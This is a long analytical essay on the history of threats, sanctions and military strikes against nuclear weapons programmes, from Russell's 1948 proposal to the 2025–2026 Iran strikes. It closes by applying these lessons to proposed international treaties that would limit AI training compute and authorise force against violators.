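Perkins doubts that Russell simply forgot, since the 1951 statement admits so much. He finds the denials essentially correct if they refer to an attack without an ultimatum, and suspects that Russell later obscured the record because the Marseille letter embarrassed him. Blitz would not call even the ultimatum preventive war, because the Soviets could have avoided war by complying. Perkins later replied that he and Blitz essentially agree and differ only over the term. Still, a threat differs less from an attack when the person making it expects a refusal, as Russell did in May 1948.

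No government was willing to adopt Russell's plan. Even if Washington had adopted it, the Soviets would have had reason to doubt that the United States would risk losing Western Europe.

### The American debate on preventive war

Some American officers wanted to strike first. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea was widespread in planning after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated the American ideal of never striking first. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A week later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

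The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was weaker than it looked, because the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself bring about surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which ended the monopoly.

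American intelligence also gave leaders little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Neither of Fearon's conditions for preventive war held, because American leaders expected their advantage to last and knew they could lose Europe in a war.

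The most careful official rejection of preventive war came in April 1950 in NSC-68, a strategy review that Truman had ordered that January. It estimated that an American atomic attack would not force the Soviet government to give in, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. It also said, in a passage Blitz quotes, that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It expected many people, particularly in Western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards.

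*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers the American aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason for restraint. The effect of morality alone is hard to judge, because American leaders never had to choose between their conscience and an attack that was likely to work. The aversion was to starting a war rather than to bombing civilians, since the same government had destroyed Japanese cities a few years earlier.

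*Ethical Realism*, excerpted in VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), argues that history completely vindicated containment, because the Soviet Union turned out weaker than it seemed and eventually crumbled. That is a strong argument for what Truman did, but a weaker guide for a government deciding in advance, since nobody in 1946 could know that the two countries would get through the next four decades without a nuclear war.

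The first obstacle was that the United States lacked the capability to enforce a limit. It could have done the Soviet Union enormous damage, but could not have made it give up the bomb without unacceptable losses. Because its intelligence was poor, it did not know how soon its monopoly would end, and few leaders were willing to start another war.

### Washington and China's programme, 1963–1964

Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) explains that China's leaders decided in May 1958 to build nuclear weapons so that they would not have to depend on others for their security. By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of warheads, and its aircraft could reach the Chinese sites it knew about. It was much stronger than in 1946 and faced a much weaker target.

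President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive (2001), he and his advisers considered bombing it or sending covert paramilitary teams, and discussed preventive military action with senior officials from Taiwan. Burr and Richelson report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that the administration also began a huge intelligence effort.

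The Soviet Union had assisted China's nuclear programme in the 1950s but had since broken with Beijing. In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a partial ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Burr and Richelson read Kennedy's instruction as an attempt to explore joint action, by force if necessary. The historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no specific plan in mind.

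Three months later a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would change less than people feared. The bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory (quoted by the National Security Archive), but the United States would remain vastly stronger even if China built intercontinental missiles. The study predicted that China would continue its border probes and support for revolutionary movements, and concluded that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

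In the spring of 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined four ways to attack China's nuclear sites: American air strikes, air strikes from Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and sabotage by teams dropped by parachute. He doubted that the United States had found all the important sites, and thought that even a successful attack would only delay a Chinese bomb. He concluded that such a bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

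His doubts about the intelligence were well founded. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and had concentrated on a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou. When China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, the fallout showed that it contained enriched uranium, so bombing Baotou would not have prevented the test.

A month before the test, President Lyndon Johnson and his chief advisers had decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They preferred to let the test happen but were still willing to explore joint action with Moscow. When the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the matter with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

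The United States could have damaged China's nuclear programme, but it knew too little about the programme to be confident of stopping it, and its leaders were unwilling to attack just to delay it. They never threatened to bomb China unless it stopped, so the case does not show how China would have responded to such an ultimatum.

### Soviet threats to China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union came closer to making such a threat, during a border dispute. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed. The Soviets wanted talks, but when Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, the operator refused to connect him.

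Moscow then put military pressure on China and hinted that it might attack the country's nuclear sites. It moved more troops to the border, and in August its forces destroyed a Chinese unit in Xinjiang. A few days later, at lunch in Washington, a Soviet diplomat asked a State Department official how the United States would react to such an attack. Washington had asked Moscow much the same question about China in 1963. Neither government got the approval it might have hoped for. President Nixon had already told his advisers that letting China be crushed in a war would be against American interests.

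China's leaders appear to have become much more worried in late August, after American newspapers reported that Moscow had been asking other governments about a possible strike. On 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport, and they agreed in principle to avoid clashes and resume talks. Five days later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that an attack on China's nuclear test site was possible. In October China publicly agreed to negotiate.

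The Soviet threats had some success in compelling China, which agreed to negotiate after months of refusing. No one can tell how much the nuclear hints contributed, because the Soviets were also threatening China with a large conventional army. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously intended to strike. An attack would have been very risky because China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, some of its few weapons might have survived, and the Soviet Union could have become trapped in a long land war against a country of some 800 million people.

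Assurance was the weakest part of the Soviet threat, which helped bring China into negotiations but did not convince its leaders that negotiating would prevent an attack. They feared that the Soviet delegation's arrival for the talks on 20 October would be cover for a surprise attack. Many of them left Beijing beforehand, and on 18 October China's armed forces went on high alert.

China and the Soviet Union left the border dispute unresolved for another two decades. The Soviets had used the danger to China's nuclear sites as leverage over the border, but did not require China to give up the bomb as a condition of peace. China tested nuclear weapons twice in late September, less than three weeks after the airport meeting.

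## Strikes, sabotage and sanctions against smaller nuclear programmes

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever bombed China's nuclear sites, but governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) counts 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and Iran has suffered two bombing campaigns since June 2025. Other governments, including Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, gave up their programmes under pressure before anyone bombed them.

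### Osirak and its aftermath

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium enriched until most of it is uranium-235, the rare kind that splits easily. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and that many people thought would give Iraq plutonium. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iranian aircraft had attacked the reactor in September 1980 but did only minor damage.

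Iraq had bought Osirak for peaceful purposes, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN agency whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Israel had given Iraq no ultimatum and wanted to remove a capability rather than change Saddam's mind, so the raid was a preventive attack, not coercion in the strict sense.

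However, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), using several new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had not intended Osirak to produce plutonium for bombs. It wanted know-how that it could use if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside the inspection system. After the raid, Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route, and it wasted much of its effort. Even so, it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

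Ten years of secret work make it hard to defend the opposite view, quoted in a post on Duck of Minerva, that the raid halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". The post contrasts that view with the research of Dan Reiter, a political scientist who regards the raid's success as a myth. A better case for the raid is that Iraq, which presumably wanted the know-how for a reason, might have pursued plutonium and enriched uranium together if Osirak had remained intact. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and Braut-Hegghammer herself accepts that the raid forced it onto a slower route.

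The disagreement is partly about which year to look at. Suppose, for illustration, that without the raid Iraq had a 40 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme that would have taken 8 years to produce a bomb, and that after the raid it was certain to start one but needed 12 years. The raid would then have cut the chance of an Iraqi bomb within ten years from 40 per cent to zero, but raised the chance within fifteen years from 40 per cent to 100.

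Iraq never reached the later date, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Israel could not have counted on that in 1981. Bombing did not end the programme in 1991 either. Fuhrmann notes that many American bombs missed and that some plants escaped because the United States did not know about them. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit UN inspectors, who found and dismantled much of what was left.

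Israel's second raid of this kind, in September 2007, had fewer complications than the first. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not rebuild, and few foreign leaders objected. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the reactor, because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Syria fell into civil war less than four years after the raid, so it is impossible to know whether the government would have tried again.

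### What the statistics show

Kreps and Fuhrmann find that peacetime attacks caused modest delays to nuclear programmes. Wartime attacks achieved less, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The Allied campaign against a plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, shows how much effort a short delay could take. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set back production by a few months. Saboteurs later sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany.

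Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and they are not independent, since several hit the same plant or country. Even so, the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law and the most likely to bring censure.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Its data cover 1941 to 2000 and include plans that nobody carried out. In the 1980s, for example, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. States are more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they have a history of violent conflict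 with the target, when the target's government is highly autocratic, or when the two countries' foreign policies diverge widely.

Fuhrmann illustrates the role of violent conflict with Algeria. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. The statistical estimate for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which is clearly above zero but imprecise. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, other researchers obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. That rules out a calculation error but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case.

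In the working paper behind the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reach the more worrying conclusion that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers, who will accept substantial costs if they feel threatened enough. Individual cases suggest that such costs can deter. Washington decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and Indian officials feared condemnation if they struck Kahuta. The difference may arise because the study counts plans together with attacks. A government that plans a strike but drops it as too costly appears in the data as a would-be attacker, so the study may show only that high costs do not stop governments from seriously considering a strike.

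### Iran before the bombing

Iran has faced nearly every step of the enforcement ladder. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, and changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials reportedly estimated that this delayed the nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but sceptics thought the delay was much shorter because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The same method would not work again once Iran knew about the worm.

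Sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports tightened sharply in 2012 and badly damaged its economy, but Iran kept installing centrifuges and had about 19,000 by late 2013. Talks made real progress only when the United States stopped insisting that Iran give up all enrichment. Under the 2015 deal, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, kept a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions.

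Critics of the Iran nuclear deal objected that some of its limits would lapse after 10 or 15 years and that it did not cover missiles or the armed groups Iran supports. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller points out that he did so although the evidence showed Iran was complying, and argues that sanctions stop working as a threat once a government concludes that it will suffer them whatever it does.

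Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. A kilogram at 90 per cent contains as much uranium-235 as 127 kilograms of natural uranium or 1.5 kilograms at 60 per cent, so Iran had already done most of the enrichment needed for bombs. The renewed sanctions were at least as harsh as those that led to the deal, but the government imposing them had just broken that deal and was making wider demands.

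### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Israel began bombing that day, and no inspector has ever seen the plant. The United States joined the attack, dropping 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and after 12 days of war Trump said that Iran's programme was "obliterated".

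Before the attack, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost daily. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in TRT World's *IAEA* that they made about a dozen visits in the months after the attack but could not enter the three bombed sites. In November 2025 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran was not enriching uranium because its plants had been attacked.

Negotiations resumed in February 2026 while the United States assembled its largest-ever military force in the region. Trump repeatedly threatened to use it if Iran refused a deal. According to the Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, Washington wanted Iran to end all enrichment, cut back its long-range missile programme and stop supporting groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah. Iran was willing to discuss only nuclear matters, and its president said it was open to "any kind of verification". After the third round of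 talks Trump said he was unhappy with Iran's answers, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

The threat failed as compellence, although Iran had seen the bombers eight months earlier and had little reason to think it was a bluff. The demands were large, and a government that gave up both its enrichment and its missiles would have had little left to resist the next demand. Washington could argue that Iran was using the talks to gain time, but the attack also gave other governments reason to think that negotiating with the United States may not protect them from being attacked by it.

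The 2026 campaign did little new damage to Iran's enrichment plants, which were already in ruins, apart from blocking the entrances to the underground halls at Natanz. DNA News Agency's *Israel, US focused strikes on nuclear weaponization over enrichment during Iran war* reports a satellite study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The study found that the main nuclear targets were places where Iran could turn enriched uranium into a weapon, such as an explosives site at Parchin and university laboratories. The institute thinks these strikes probably added considerably to the time Iran would need to complete a bomb.

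The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* goes through the programme step by step.

| Part of the programme | What the strikes did | What Iran may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Ore processing | Destroyed the only plant | Stocks of processed ore |
| Conversion into gas for enrichment | Destroyed the only plant | The ability to build a secret one |
| Centrifuges | Probably wrecked many of the 18,000 running at Natanz and Fordow | Nearly 4,000 that were not running in June 2025, and perhaps others at unknown sites |
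| Uranium metal for bomb cores | Destroyed the main plant | Laboratories elsewhere |
| Scientists | Killed an estimated 11 to 20 | Many others with the same training |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | Buried much of it under Isfahan | Enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment |

The uranium in the last row is the most valuable item, and the strikes seem to have left it largely intact. American intelligence agencies watch Isfahan and say they could very probably detect an attempt to dig the uranium out. They cannot be sure all of it is there, because Iran may have moved some before or during the bombing in June 2025.

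Intense fighting wound down in April 2026, but the war has not ended. On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Bahrain reported intercepting Iranian attacks the next day, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Trump suggested on 12 November that he did not need a deal with Iran to end the war.

Inspections are also at a standstill. According to an IAEA report of 13 November, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency cannot locate or check 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, so it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. In September, inspectors visited only the Russian-fuelled power station at Bushehr. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security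 Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. When the Council took up the matter in October, Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda.

Accounts differ on whether Iran has tried to repair its nuclear sites. In July CNN saw repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Grossi said in October that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair its damaged nuclear facilities. He may not have counted Parchin, which is a military complex, or Pickaxe Mountain.

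Supporters of the strikes can say that diplomacy had left Iran with enough uranium for about ten bombs and thousands of centrifuges to enrich it further, and that most of the centrifuges are now gone. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since. Opponents can answer that Iran enriched to 60 per cent only after the United States had left a working agreement, and that inspectors knew where the uranium was until the bombing started. Both sides cite accurate facts. The strikes very likely made any Iranian attempt to build a bomb slower and harder to detect.

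Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and the United States has met Iran's conditions. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, since both attacks came after critical IAEA findings. In November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if inspectors' findings could lead to air strikes, because a government that feared an attack would have a reason to keep out even honest inspectors.

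### Pressure on allies

The United States has had more success with countries it protects. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, doubts that this is only because a state with a strong protector doesn't need its own bomb, which is the usual explanation. He studied West Germany, which showed an interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 despite American protection. No ally can be certain that its protector will keep its promise, so an ally in a dangerous place may want a bomb as well. In Gerzhoy's account, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it stops.

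Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing. He cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. West Germany was one of them, although it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons.

A threat to leave gives the ally one more reason to want a bomb, so the promise to stay has to be very believable. Miller complains that Gerzhoy does not make clear what would be enough. When President Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force that the NATO allies would have shared, West Germany again showed interest in a bomb of its own.

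South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974. He wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington put strong pressure on Park and also lobbied his suppliers. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that the United States needed help from Canada and France to stop the sale. According to a CIA account in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 to avoid friction with the United States and suspended the weapons programme that December, though some activity continued.

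Taiwan was harder to convince. In September 1976 it pledged not to reprocess used fuel, but the next year inspectors caught it trying to use fuel from its research reactor outside the facility, according to The Diplomat (2016). In April 1977 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed to shut the reactor down. In 1978 American visitors found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and Washington pressed harder. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Taiwan began secret work on plutonium again in the late 1980s. The United States stopped that too, and the reactor closed for good in 1988, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

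Kogan (2013), in *Proliferation Among Friends*, argues that threats to abandon Taiwan repeatedly failed to persuade it to stop. He thinks the United States succeeded because it forced Taiwan to accept intrusive inspections that uncovered the nuclear work, and then had the equipment dismantled. This explanation fits fairly well with Gerzhoy's, though the two seem to conflict. Taiwan made promises under pressure and broke them, and inspectors found out. Taiwan had to let the inspectors in because it relied on the United States for its survival.

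### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Even in South Korea and Taiwan, the United States was trying to stop programmes that had already begun. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the most important success of sanctions has been deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. He dates this deterrence to the 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that required penalties for countries that broke non-proliferation rules. In his analysis, sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way.

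The two findings have a common cause. A government that relies on American trade or protection has a lot to lose from sanctions, so it does not start a nuclear programme. The governments that do start are isolated ones that American sanctions can hardly hurt, so sanctions against them usually fail. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can therefore be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 governments would like a bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 12 of those 15, and the other 8 governments start programmes. Sanctions then persuade 2 of the 8 to stop. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 25 per cent, although the policy has stopped 14 of the 20 governments.

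Miller tests this on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, on a new collection of American sanctions cases, and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. His evidence that new programmes became rarer after the late 1970s is strong, but other things changed then too. One critic of his later book, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, says he neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Some governments may have held back because of Soviet pressure or because they had lost interest.

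Miller's findings strengthen the case for announcing penalties for forbidden AI projects early. They give less reason to expect such penalties to deter China, which already has advanced projects and does not rely on the United States for its security.

### Libya and North Korea

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British experts soon removed the equipment. In return he received relief from sanctions and informal assurances about his security. Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq nine months earlier. The invasion may well have hurried him, but after years of sanctions Libya had already offered to trade its weapons programmes for better relations. He was also giving up rather little, because his engineers had never built a working enrichment plant from the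 centrifuge parts they had bought.

North Korea's nuclear programme was much further along by the early 1990s. In 1992 the IAEA found irregularities in the country's account of its nuclear work, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". Such a war would have been terrible, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Instead, North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

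The freeze held for eight years. Miller acknowledges that North Korea violated the spirit of the deal by secretly starting to enrich uranium, but stresses that the United States had by then repeatedly delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Braut-Hegghammer concludes from the freeze that engagement restrains such states better than isolation. But North Korea also gained a second route to the bomb during those years, through uranium enrichment.

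In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, with American support, and in October rebels killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament deal had been a way to leave the country defenceless before an invasion. Khamenei made a similar point in a speech that March, contrasting Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to retreat. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, a North Korean vice foreign minister angrily rejected the comparison.

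These statements are partly self-serving. North Korea had tested two bombs before anyone attacked Gaddafi, so his fate cannot explain why it built them, though it is a convenient reason to keep them. NATO's members could say that they intervened to protect civilians and had never promised to let Gaddafi attack his own people. But a government deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to him than about NATO's reasons. Miller lists Libya with Iraq, North Korea and Iran as countries the United States punished after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. Iraq dismantled its forbidden weapons after 1991, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States invaded in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active.

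### When coercion worked

South Korea and Taiwan, the clearest successes, both relied on the United States for protection and would have been in great danger without it. Neither was close to a bomb, both needed foreign suppliers, and both could expect to keep US protection if they obeyed. Because these conditions appeared together, the two cases cannot show which was decisive. Libya suggests that an early-stage programme and a credible offer may be enough without an alliance. The 2015 deal with Iran suggests that even an advanced programme can be open to bargaining if the demand is limited and the reward is large, though the deal lasted only three years.

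The success of military attacks has depended more on the programme's layout. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, which Israel destroyed in a single raid. Fuhrmann warned long before 2025 that Iran had at least six important sites and that an attack there was much less likely to succeed. Braut-Hegghammer expected that a country with only a few laboratories might decide after an attack that rebuilding was not worth it. She expected a country that had mastered every stage of making nuclear fuel to be able to rebuild sooner and to have more people with a stake in doing so. Such a country might also decide that only a bomb would prevent the next attack.

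All these judgements rest on a biased sample. Sanctions look weaker than they are, for the reason Miller gives. Air strikes probably look more effective than they are, because governments tend to attack only when they expect to succeed. If the United States had bombed China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994, the average result might be much worse. The record is also incomplete because of secrecy. Historians learned how hard the United States had pressed Taiwan and South Korea only when it released its files decades later, and any similar successes since then may still be classified.

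## A treaty that authorises force

Bernard Baruch wanted a treaty to fix the penalties for building a secret atomic bomb before anyone built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wants much the same for superintelligence. Unlike Baruch, he has named force as the final penalty, and he would use it even against states that never signed.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in TIME on 29 March, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that making superintelligence safe could easily take decades. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and lower the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside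 the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed members should also make it known that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, complains that opponents have misquoted this as a call to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. He meant a strike on someone who defied a ban that the world's governments had already agreed on. He sees no reason to use nuclear weapons, because a conventional missile would do. He also rejects private violence, both on moral grounds and because, if someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips and carry on.

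The force he wants resembles the force behind a tax law, which people can foresee and avoid by paying their taxes. He mentioned air strikes openly because wars have started when one side failed to understand what the other would fight over. His example is a theory that Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939 for a willingness to give way.

The comparison with tax law fits treaty members better than outsiders. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing the treaty. Another replied that members of the Biological Weapons Convention would surely act if a non-member flagrantly made such weapons. They probably would, but the convention does not authorise anyone to attack.

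Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement on the book's website, they accept limited military action against a state that insists on building it, and even war if that state escalates.

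### Limits and inspections

MIRI's researchers turned the idea into a legal text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

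Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, so even repeating that run would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

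The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would be affected. At full speed, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need two years to reach 10^24. But they could pass 10^22 in about a week, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could conduct runs that the rules require them to report.

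A fixed limit would gradually lose its effect, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level anyone monitors. They therefore also want to ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

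A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site the other country has not declared. If the coalition's Executive Council agreed, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures might not uncover a well-hidden project.

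The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar technical limits but distributes power quite differently.

| Question | Draft on the book's website | Agreement of November 2025 |
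|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possibly added later |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | All council members |
| Who approves a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations? | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
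| Who sets overall policy? | A conference of all members, with one vote each | The council |

The November draft keeps the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, which makes it a more realistic treaty for Washington and Beijing to sign. But an inspection that a suspected country can veto does little to reassure its rival, which would then have to rely on its own spies or on Article XII.

### Protective Actions

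Article XII would let any member take Protective Actions, which include hacking a project, seizing its chips and destroying them by military force. The member would need credible evidence that a state or private group, inside or outside the coalition, was building superintelligence in breach of the limits or was about to start. The member would not need the Executive Council's permission.

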